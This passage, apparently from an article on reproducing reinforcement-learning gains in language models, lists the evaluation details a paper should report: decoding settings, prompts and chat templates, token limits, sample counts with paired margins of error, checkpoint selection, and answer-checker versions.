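Verma advises anyone who can't reproduce a score to check the number of samples, the decoding settings and the program that extracts the answers before looking for other causes. Readers can do this only if the paper provides the details. A paper that reports a gain from reinforcement learning should include:

- the training sampler's temperature, top-p, top-k and min-p, including any values inherited from the software or the model's configuration file
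- whether the learner applies the same temperature and cut-off, and any correction for numerical differences
- the test sampler for every model, including the baseline, and how the developers chose it
- the full prompt, chat template, system message and thinking mode in training and in testing
- limits on tokens and turns, and the share of attempts that reached each limit before and after training
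- the number of prompts, attempts per prompt and seeds, with a paired margin of error for the gain
- the prompts used to select the checkpoint and the decoding settings
- the version of the answer checker and, for agents, the harness and its tools
- the gain under at least one other temperature, with both models retested.
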